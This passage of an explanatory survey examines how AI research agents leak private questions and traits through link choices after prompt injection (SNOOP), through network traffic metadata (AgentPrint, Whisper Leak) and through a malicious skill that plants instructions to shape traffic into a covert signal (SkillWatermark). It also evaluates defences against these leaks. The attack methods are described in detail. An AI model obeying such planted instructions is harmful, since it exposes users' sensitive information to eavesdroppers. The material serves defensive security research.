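| Spotlighting | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 89% | 83% |
| Firewalls | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 87% | 80% |
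| Task Shield | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 88% | 81% |
| FIDES | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 92% | 77% |

Liang and colleagues implement Spotlighting by putting a special character between the words of every web page. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes this as one of three ways to mark untrusted text. The agent can then identify the links as coming from an untrusted source, but it can still open them, as it does with most links on the web.

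Firewalls filters both what comes in and what goes out. The incoming filter uses a language model prompted to remove planted instructions that are unrelated to the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) prints the prompt in full. A link to further references is related to the task, so the prompt doesn't call for removing it. The outgoing filter removes unnecessary private details from search terms and addresses, but SNOOP's addresses contain none.

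Task Shield scores how much each tool call contributes to the user's goal. In this test, it allowed any search or page request that scored at least 0.5 out of 1. The link that best matches the private question also contributes most to the goal, so the check tends to approve the requests that leak information. *The Task Shield* (2024) acknowledges that attackers may adapt to its language-model judge, but SNOOP does not need to deceive the judge.

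### How FIDES was configured

The result for FIDES is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues labelled the user's question and other private context confidential, and everything from the web untrusted, and checked outgoing calls against these labels. The result depends on whether they counted a request for a web page as public output, which they do not state.

FIDES can't have both treated the question as confidential and strictly applied the rule that only permitted readers may receive data, because the attacker got a readable path in 92 per cent of StackExchange runs. Under such a policy, the planner's conversation would be confidential from the start because it contains the question, and so would any search terms the planner wrote. FIDES would then refuse the first search, and the agent would never reach the attacker's site.

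Two configurations would fit the result. The policy may have let agents read the web freely, as Costa and colleagues did in their tests. Or it may have treated page requests as public output but allowed them when the decision to make them was trusted. That exception would cover the first search, which the planner makes before it has read anything untrusted. Later, the planner could pass on the attacker's addresses unchanged in variables, which would satisfy the check on private data because the attacker wrote the addresses.

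In either case, the test confirms that FIDES does not track what the choice of a call reveals, a limit that Costa and colleagues state themselves. The test provides little evidence about what a stricter policy could do with the same labels. Such a policy could refuse every page request that the planner decides on after reading something confidential, but then the agent could not research a confidential question on the web.

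Costa and colleagues also treat the user's messages as public by default, so their original set-up would not treat a StackExchange question as secret. This default makes sense for an assistant whose sensitive data is in mailboxes and company files, but for a research agent, the most sensitive data may be the user's question.

### A plan written before any page is read

SNOOP depends on the agent choosing which links to open after it has read the attacker's page. An agent with a fixed plan, such as CaMeL, makes that choice before it reads any pages. For the influenza question, its program might run four searches, fetch the first three results of each and have a quarantined model summarise them. The medical page could be among the results, but the program wouldn't open the reference link on it, so the attacker's site would receive no request. The search terms and the pages fetched would still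 depend on the question, but SNOOP's attacker can't see those.

The plan has to fix the calls in advance, as well as the goals. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) warns that an agent with a high-level plan can still be attacked if a model decides how to carry out each step from the live page. The agent in the influenza example had this problem because it listed its subtasks before reaching the attacker's site but chose which links to open while browsing it.

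*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Baya, a web agent that writes a complete Python program before it accesses the live site. Baya completed 77.8 per cent of 581 benchmark tasks, compared with 66.7 per cent for an otherwise similar agent that chose each step as it went. No planted instruction succeeded against Baya, while 16.2 per cent succeeded against the other agent. Baya was slower, averaging 327 seconds per task compared with 87.

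Before Baya can plan, somebody has to describe every operation that a site offers, which Chow and colleagues did by hand. That is feasible for a shop or a code repository but not for research on the open web, where nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will need. Chow and colleagues also exclude tasks in which the agent has to derive its next operations from what it reads, and they trust the site's operator, who is the attacker in SNOOP.

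If the plan lets a quarantined model pick links, the side channel comes back. Leaving the user's memory out of that model's prompt protects the memory but not the current question, which the model needs in order to choose well.

### Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval

Liang and colleagues propose Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), a defence that lets the agent choose links freely but hides its choices. SOR downloads everything that a page links to, whatever the user has asked. The agent then picks links and reads pages in this local copy, so its choices cause no outside requests. On the attacker's first page in the influenza example, SOR would fetch both "Clinical Outcomes" and "Biological Mechanisms", and the log would look the same whichever topic interested the user. The approach resembles Lampson's masking, in which visible activity follows a schedule that doesn't depend on the secret.

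When the agent needs a page that SOR has not downloaded, SOR fetches it along with randomly chosen others, in random order. These decoys make it harder to tell which page the agent needed, but don't completely hide it.

| | Without SOR | With SOR |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, StackExchange questions | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Recall, StackExchange questions | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| F1, StackExchange questions | 0.89 | 0.39 |
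| Precision, user profiles | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Recall, user profiles | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| F1, user profiles | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Recall stays high because the log still contains the pages that the agent wanted. Precision falls because it now contains many others too, and the attacker can't tell which ones mattered. (The F1 scores are averages over individual questions or profiles, so they don't follow exactly from the average precision and recall.)

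On StackExchange questions, SOR increased the number of page fetches from 6.5 to 27.9 and the time the model spent from 224 to 285 seconds. The model also processed about 1.3 times as many tokens. The increases were similar for the dialogues. Liang and colleagues don't report whether the agents' answers stayed as good with SOR. Fetching every link also puts more load on honest websites, and it can be risky if opening a link triggers an action, such as confirming a subscription.

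An F1 of 0.39 is still well above the 0.10 to 0.13 that SNOOP reached without real choices, although that comparison used only one agent and model. A precision of 0.29 means that about 29% of the attacker's guesses are right. For a question about a serious illness, even a short list that includes the right diagnosis may reveal more than the user wanted.

An attacker who knows about SOR could probably do better. If he offers four links per page on four levels, the site has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pages, far more than the 28 or so that SOR fetches per question. The agent therefore has to return for deeper pages, with new decoys each time. The attacker could then look for a sequence of pages that all concern one question, which random decoys are unlikely to form. Liang and colleagues found that the agent's private choices reveal much more than the mixture of downloads does, so separating those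 choices from the decoys would be worth the effort. They don't report testing SOR against such an attacker.

SOR also doesn't hide which outside page the agent was reading. The attacker could plant a different link on each page he can edit. Because SOR fetches every link, the agent would send a request to his site whenever it visited one of those pages, whether or not the link interested it. Liang and colleagues deliberately ignored the topic of the page with the planted link in their experiments, but a real attacker would have no reason to ignore it.

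SOR changes only which pages the agent fetches, so the search engine still receives the agent's search terms. *MosaicLeaks* (Laradji, Taslakian and Pardinas, 2026) tested research agents on 1,001 tasks that required both private company documents and web searches. A language model given only the search terms could often work out what the agent was researching and what the documents contained. Terms that looked harmless individually could reveal a secret when combined. Telling the agents to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training them only to complete more tasks made the leak worse.

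## What network traffic reveals about an agent's work

SNOOP's attacker sees only the requests that reach his own site. The user's broadband provider carries the agent's traffic to every site and can watch it without planting a link or other text. Encryption hides the contents of that traffic but not its destinations, timing or volume. Researchers have used these to infer what a research agent was looking into, which agent a person was using, and whether a conversation was about a particular topic.

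### What encryption leaves visible

Agents normally reach websites and hosted models through TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. TLS hides a page's text and the part of its address after the domain. The domain itself usually stays readable, because the agent's computer looks it up in the domain name system and then includes it in its first message to the server. If the flat-hunter's agent reads a page on a divorce lawyer's site, her internet provider can see the lawyer's domain but not which page the agent read.

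TLS also leaves sizes almost unchanged. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant.

What an observer learns depends on which connection it can watch:

| Connection | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| User to agent service | The company that runs the service, and the size and timing of what the user sends and receives |
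| Agent to model | The size and timing of each request and reply, which also indicate how many steps the agent takes |
| Agent to websites | The domains the agent visits, with their order, timing and data volumes |

If the agent runs on a company's servers, the user's broadband provider sees only the user's connection to the agent. If the agent runs on the user's laptop and uses a hosted model, the provider sees the agent's connections to the model and to outside services. Running the model on the laptop too removes the connection to the model, but not the connections to outside services.

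Defences against prompt injection don't help here, because the leak doesn't require an injection. A fixed plan like CaMeL's would stop SNOOP, but the broadband provider would still see the domain of every page the agent fetches. The formal models behind FIDES and PlanTERS omit network traffic.

### Inferring a question from a list of domains

Some people run a research agent on their own computer so that no AI company sees their questions. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what this setup still exposes. The main agent tested, GPT Researcher, splits a question into parts and searches the web for each. It visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per question, which gives an observer far more information than one person's occasional browsing.

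The attacker in the study can be a broadband provider, an employer running a firewall, or anyone else on the network route. The attacker can't see real users' questions, so it runs the same kind of agent on its own questions and records the domains the agent contacts. It then gives a language model five of these domain lists with their questions, adds the victim's domain list, and asks the model to guess the victim's question. Jeong and colleagues took 163 questions from three public collections used in search research. They kept 20 from each collection for testing and used GPT-4o to make the guesses.

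They counted a guess as good if it would send an agent to similar places, even in different words. For example, "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" is a useful reconstruction of a question about digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. GPT-4 rated each guess from 0 to 1 on several scales. The table shows average ratings for 20 questions from one collection, including two countermeasures:

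| What the observer sees | Same task | Same kind of source | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Full page addresses | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| A tenth of the domains | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 2 per cent of the domains | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| All domains, mixed with those of one decoy question | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| All domains, mixed with those of five decoy questions | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

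Jeong and colleagues summarise the first row as recovering over 73 per cent of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. That figure is an average rating, not the share of questions the attacker recovered. The scale also makes weak guesses look better than they are. With 2 per cent of the domains, which is one or two per question, the attacker scored 0.35 for the task, probably because many research questions involve similar tasks. The rating for the subject, which matters most for privacy, was 0.52.

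The GPT Researcher data was also cleaner than a broadband provider's would be, because the researchers took the domains from the agent's own log of the pages it chose to visit. A provider would also see the advertisements, trackers and other files that those pages load. AutoGen's recorded traffic included all of this, and the guesses for it scored 0.57 for the task and 0.63 for the kind of source. Some of the gap between the two agents' scores may come from differences in how they browse. Timing information did not consistently improve the guesses, so most of the information seems to come from the domains.

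### From questions to a profile

An observer who watches for longer can combine evidence from several questions. Jeong and colleagues invented 50 people, each described by 32 traits such as age, religion and occupation. For each person, they chose five traits and had a language model write 21 to 35 questions reflecting those traits, spread over seven sessions. Another model then guessed the traits using only the domains in the agent's traffic.

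After three sessions, the attacker typically got 6 to 10 of the 32 traits about right, meaning a similarity score above 0.7. After seven sessions, the attacker typically got 12 to 14 about right, and 19 in the best case. Average scores were highest for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment status (0.88).

Some of these scores would be high even if the attacker saw no traffic. If the invented people resemble the US population, most have health insurance and few are veterans, so an attacker who gave everyone the same answer would usually be right. But the guesses improved when the attacker saw more sessions, which is better evidence that traffic reveals these traits, because fixed answers would not improve. The attacker also scored better on the five traits per person that the questions were written to reflect than on the rest.

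### Decoys and fewer domains

Jeong and colleagues tested two ways to protect the user. In the first, a language model invents decoy questions, which the agent researches alongside the real one. For example, the agent might research how to recognise depression in a friend while also comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep. One decoy lowered the attacker's task rating from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.57. The researchers also shuffled all the domains together, intending to strengthen the defence, but the rating with five decoys rose to 0.65. The test used only 20 questions, so small differences between these figures mean little.

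To hide the user's traits, the decoys imitated a person unlike the user. The median score for occupational traits fell from 0.90 to 0.68, but scores for the other kinds of trait changed by 8 per cent or less.

Each decoy is a complete research task, so adding five to the real task requires roughly six times as many searches, page visits and model calls. Jeong and colleagues measured only part of the overhead.

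The second method is to visit fewer sites, or to rely on large general ones such as Wikipedia. A language model also rated the finished reports, and its ratings barely changed when the agent used a tenth of the domains (8.54 instead of 8.55). The attacker's task rating fell to 0.61, the same as with one decoy. This seems the better of the two methods, since it reduces traffic instead of adding to it. But it can't help when the answer exists only on a specialised site, and a model's ratings may not reflect a missing source.

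SNOOP's defence, which downloads every link on a page, would also add domains to the provider's log. Those domains would be poor decoys, because links on a medical page often lead to other medical sites.

A virtual private network (VPN) or an anonymity network such as Tor hides the domains an agent contacts from the broadband provider. Jeong and colleagues consider this kind of protection the only robust safeguard. However, a VPN company sees the domains instead, and Jeong and colleagues list VPN providers among the possible attackers.

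### AgentPrint: which agent, and whose

When the agent runs on a company's servers, the broadband provider sees a single destination and can observe only the sizes and timing of the traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that these can be enough to tell agents apart. The paper's attack, AgentPrint, targets GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish in OpenAI's store. All GPTs share the same web domain, so the destination doesn't show which one a person is using.

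Agents produce different traffic patterns depending on their work. An agent that generates images sends some text, pauses, then sends a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst during retrieval and another during the summary. Plain conversation produces a fairly even flow.

Zhang and colleagues chose 50 of the most popular GPTs that use tools and wrote 150 prompts for each, designed to make the agent do its characteristic work. An automated browser submitted the prompts while another program recorded the network traffic, producing 7,311 recordings. The researchers divided each recording into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. They then trained a neural network to identify the agent from the resulting 7,200 numbers.

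The network reached an F1 score of 0.866, averaged so that each agent counts equally. This was a closed test, in which every recording came from one of the 50 agents the network had learned. The other conditions gave somewhat lower scores:

| Traffic the observer uses | Only the 50 known agents | Unknown agents included |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the agent service | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All connections during the session | 0.866 | 0.848 |

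The second row adds, for example, files from other sites and links that the user follows from the agent's reply.

The small drop with unknown agents may understate the attacker's difficulty, because the test included only 428 recordings from 166 such agents, less than 6 per cent of the total. Zhang and colleagues report about 48 million visits to the 50 GPTs by August 2024, and more than 172 million conversations with all GPTs by October. On those figures, most real traffic would come from agents absent from the training data. The researchers also left out agents that behave like ordinary ChatGPT, discarded short text-only exchanges, and assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time.

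AgentPrint infers a user's occupation by matching the work each agent supports against a US government-sponsored database of occupations and their activities. It then combines the matches for all the agents a person uses, giving the most weight to those used most, and ranks 12 broad occupational groups. The right group was among the top three for 73.9 per cent of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9 per cent when the simulation covered all occupations. If all groups were equally common, guessing three groups would include the right one 25 per cent of the time.

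Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people which agents they preferred, and AgentPrint ranked the correct group in its top three for 69.1 per cent of them. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The participants stated their preferences directly, and the researchers simulated the errors that traffic analysis would add. The study therefore supports each step of the attack, but the researchers did not test the full attack by inferring a person's occupation from their actual traffic.

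### Topics from streamed replies

A single reply can leak information too, because most services stream it, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed how an eavesdropper can exploit this. If each token travels in its own message, subtracting the constant overhead *C* from the message's size gives the token's length. The eavesdropper can then reduce a reply to a sequence of lengths, such as 4, 5, 3, 1, 6. The longer the sequence, the fewer sensible sentences fit it, and the researchers trained a language model to write the most plausible one.

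Cloudflare, which hosts models for developers, responded by adding a field of random length to each streamed message, as Weiss and colleagues had proposed. Other services send several tokens together, although McDonald and Bar Or suspect they do so mainly to reduce the number of messages.

McDonald and Bar Or developed Whisper Leak at Microsoft. It tries to recognise the topic of a question from the overall pattern of sizes and pauses in the reply, without using individual token lengths. To test it, they used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions once each. They did this with 28 models and trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings, always testing on versions of the question that the classifier had not seen.

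Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or summarised the two across all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. At 100 per cent, the classifier can find every conversation on the topic without a false alarm. The best classifier scored at least 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models. Sending tokens in groups did not always prevent this, since classifiers still scored 99 per cent on two Qwen models that sent 4.4 tokens at a time.

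### Why a good classifier can be mostly wrong

In this experiment, almost half the questions concerned money laundering. On a real network, few do, and that changes what an alarm means.

Suppose a broadband provider wants to find customers who ask an assistant about divorce, and one conversation in 10,000 concerns it. The provider's classifier flags 99 per cent of those conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, so it is right 99 per cent of the time. In a million conversations, it gives these results:

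| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about divorce | 100 | 99 |
| Other conversations | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 flagged conversations, only 99 concern divorce. An alarm is therefore wrong 99 per cent of the time. In general, if a share *p* of conversations concern the topic, the classifier flags a share *r* of them and a share *f* of the rest, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

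The false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms here to be correct.

Repetition helps the observer. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is repeatedly asking about divorce. If false alarms are independent, two alarms for the same customer make it about 50 per cent likely that the topic is divorce, and three make it about 99 per cent likely. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a law student interested in family law might set off a false alarm every time.

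McDonald and Bar Or considered rare topics by projecting their results to a setting with 10,000 background conversations for each one about money laundering. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, the classifier scored 90.1 per cent on the combined measure. But even with a threshold so strict that it flagged only 5 per cent of the money-laundering conversations, its projected precision was 1.1 per cent, or about 90 false alarms for each correct flag.

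For 17 models, they projected a precision of 100 per cent at a recall of up to 20 per cent. This means that the classifier raised no false alarm in the test, which was too small to establish such a low rate. Four of these models fall from 100 per cent precision at 20 per cent recall to 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 test questions, a fifth of the background set, would produce exactly that figure:

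0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 0.105.

At 20 per cent recall, one false alarm would also have reduced precision from 100 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the results conservatively. They also expect a real attacker to do better with more training data and longer conversations. In their tests, more data improved the attack on GPT-4o.

### Padding, batching and false packets

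McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. Padding adds text of random length to each message. Batching sends several tokens together. Packet injection mixes in false messages at random moments. Their summary uses GPT-4o-mini, which was easy to attack and hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every message |
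| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears later and in larger pieces |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Usually two to three times the traffic |

A drop of a few percentage points in the classifier's score can matter a great deal for rare topics. In the main test, the classifier scored 98.6 per cent against GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's own service, with a projected precision of 100 per cent at 50 per cent recall. Against the same model on Azure, it scored 93.4 per cent, with a projected precision of 2.3 per cent at only 10 per cent recall. Batching worked much better for most other models. Packet injection lowered the score based on message sizes from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent for Grok 3 mini but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

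After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some other providers declined to act or had not answered by November. McDonald and Bar Or think that with padding, the attack is probably not a practical risk for now, though timing still leaks information. They are assessing a measure their own employer adopted, but their figures for rare topics support their conclusion.

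*NetEcho* (2025) reports that defences in seven real deployments still leak information, and that an attack combining several features of the traffic recovered both prompts and replies with an average success rate of 95 per cent. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillWatermark* that such reconstruction depends on specialised vocabulary, as in medicine and law. If they are right, the 95 per cent figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversation, but medical and legal conversations are among those that people most want to keep private.

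Padding individual tokens is even less effective against AgentPrint, which counts packets and bytes over the whole session. Adding a few random characters to every message doesn't change the length of the pause while an agent generates an image.

### SkillWatermark: planted text that shapes the traffic

A passive observer can use only the differences already present in the traffic. People also phrase the same question in many ways, and Li and colleagues found that phrasing could change the volume of the reply more than tenfold. Their attack, SkillWatermark, plants instructions in advance, which makes the differences in traffic larger and more regular.

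The attacker publishes a skill, a package of written instructions that users install to prepare an agent for a task. The instructions make the agent's behavior depend on the prompt. For instance, the agent gives a short answer if the prompt suggests an older user, or searches the web if the question is medical. The agent sends nothing to the attacker, but the attacker or a partner watches the user's connection and can tell a short reply from a long one and a direct answer from a search. The size, direction and timing of the traffic are enough to tell them apart, so the attack also works through a VPN.

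With two recognisable patterns per turn, four turns give

2⁴ = 16

sequences, or four bits. Li and colleagues say this distinguishes up to 16 keywords. Under their scheme, one of the sequences also occurs when the prompt contains no keyword, so an observer can reliably tell only 15 keywords from none.

SkillWatermark is a covert channel in the narrow sense, because the skill's author creates the signal deliberately. It also avoids the checks that stop other planted text. The user installed the skill, so the agent can reasonably treat its instructions as trusted, and a planner could write the skill's conditions into its plan. The reply whose length carries the signal goes to the user, who is allowed to read everything in it, so a check on recipients would not block it.

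The evidence for the attack is still limited. Li and colleagues tested whether an observer could recognise the planted pattern, but did not measure how often the observer recovers the correct keyword. The observer recognised 98.8 per cent of sessions that contained the pattern but also flagged 8 per cent of those that did not. If one session in 100 contained the pattern, about 11 per cent of the flagged sessions would actually contain it. The attack fails if the user runs several sessions at once through a VPN, because the observer can't separate them.

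Li and colleagues recommend that skill marketplaces check whether a skill produces recognisable traffic. This is difficult because many legitimate skills also vary the length of their answers or search only when necessary. Padding each message slightly wouldn't hide the difference between a short reply and one ten times as long. The service could hide it completely only by sending the same amount of data on the same schedule for every reply, which is Lampson's masking applied to the network. McDonald and Bar Or describe such constant-rate transmission as strong protection that uses a lot of bandwidth and adds a lot of delay. If the longest reply has 5,000 characters, a 500-character reply would have to be padded to ten times its size.
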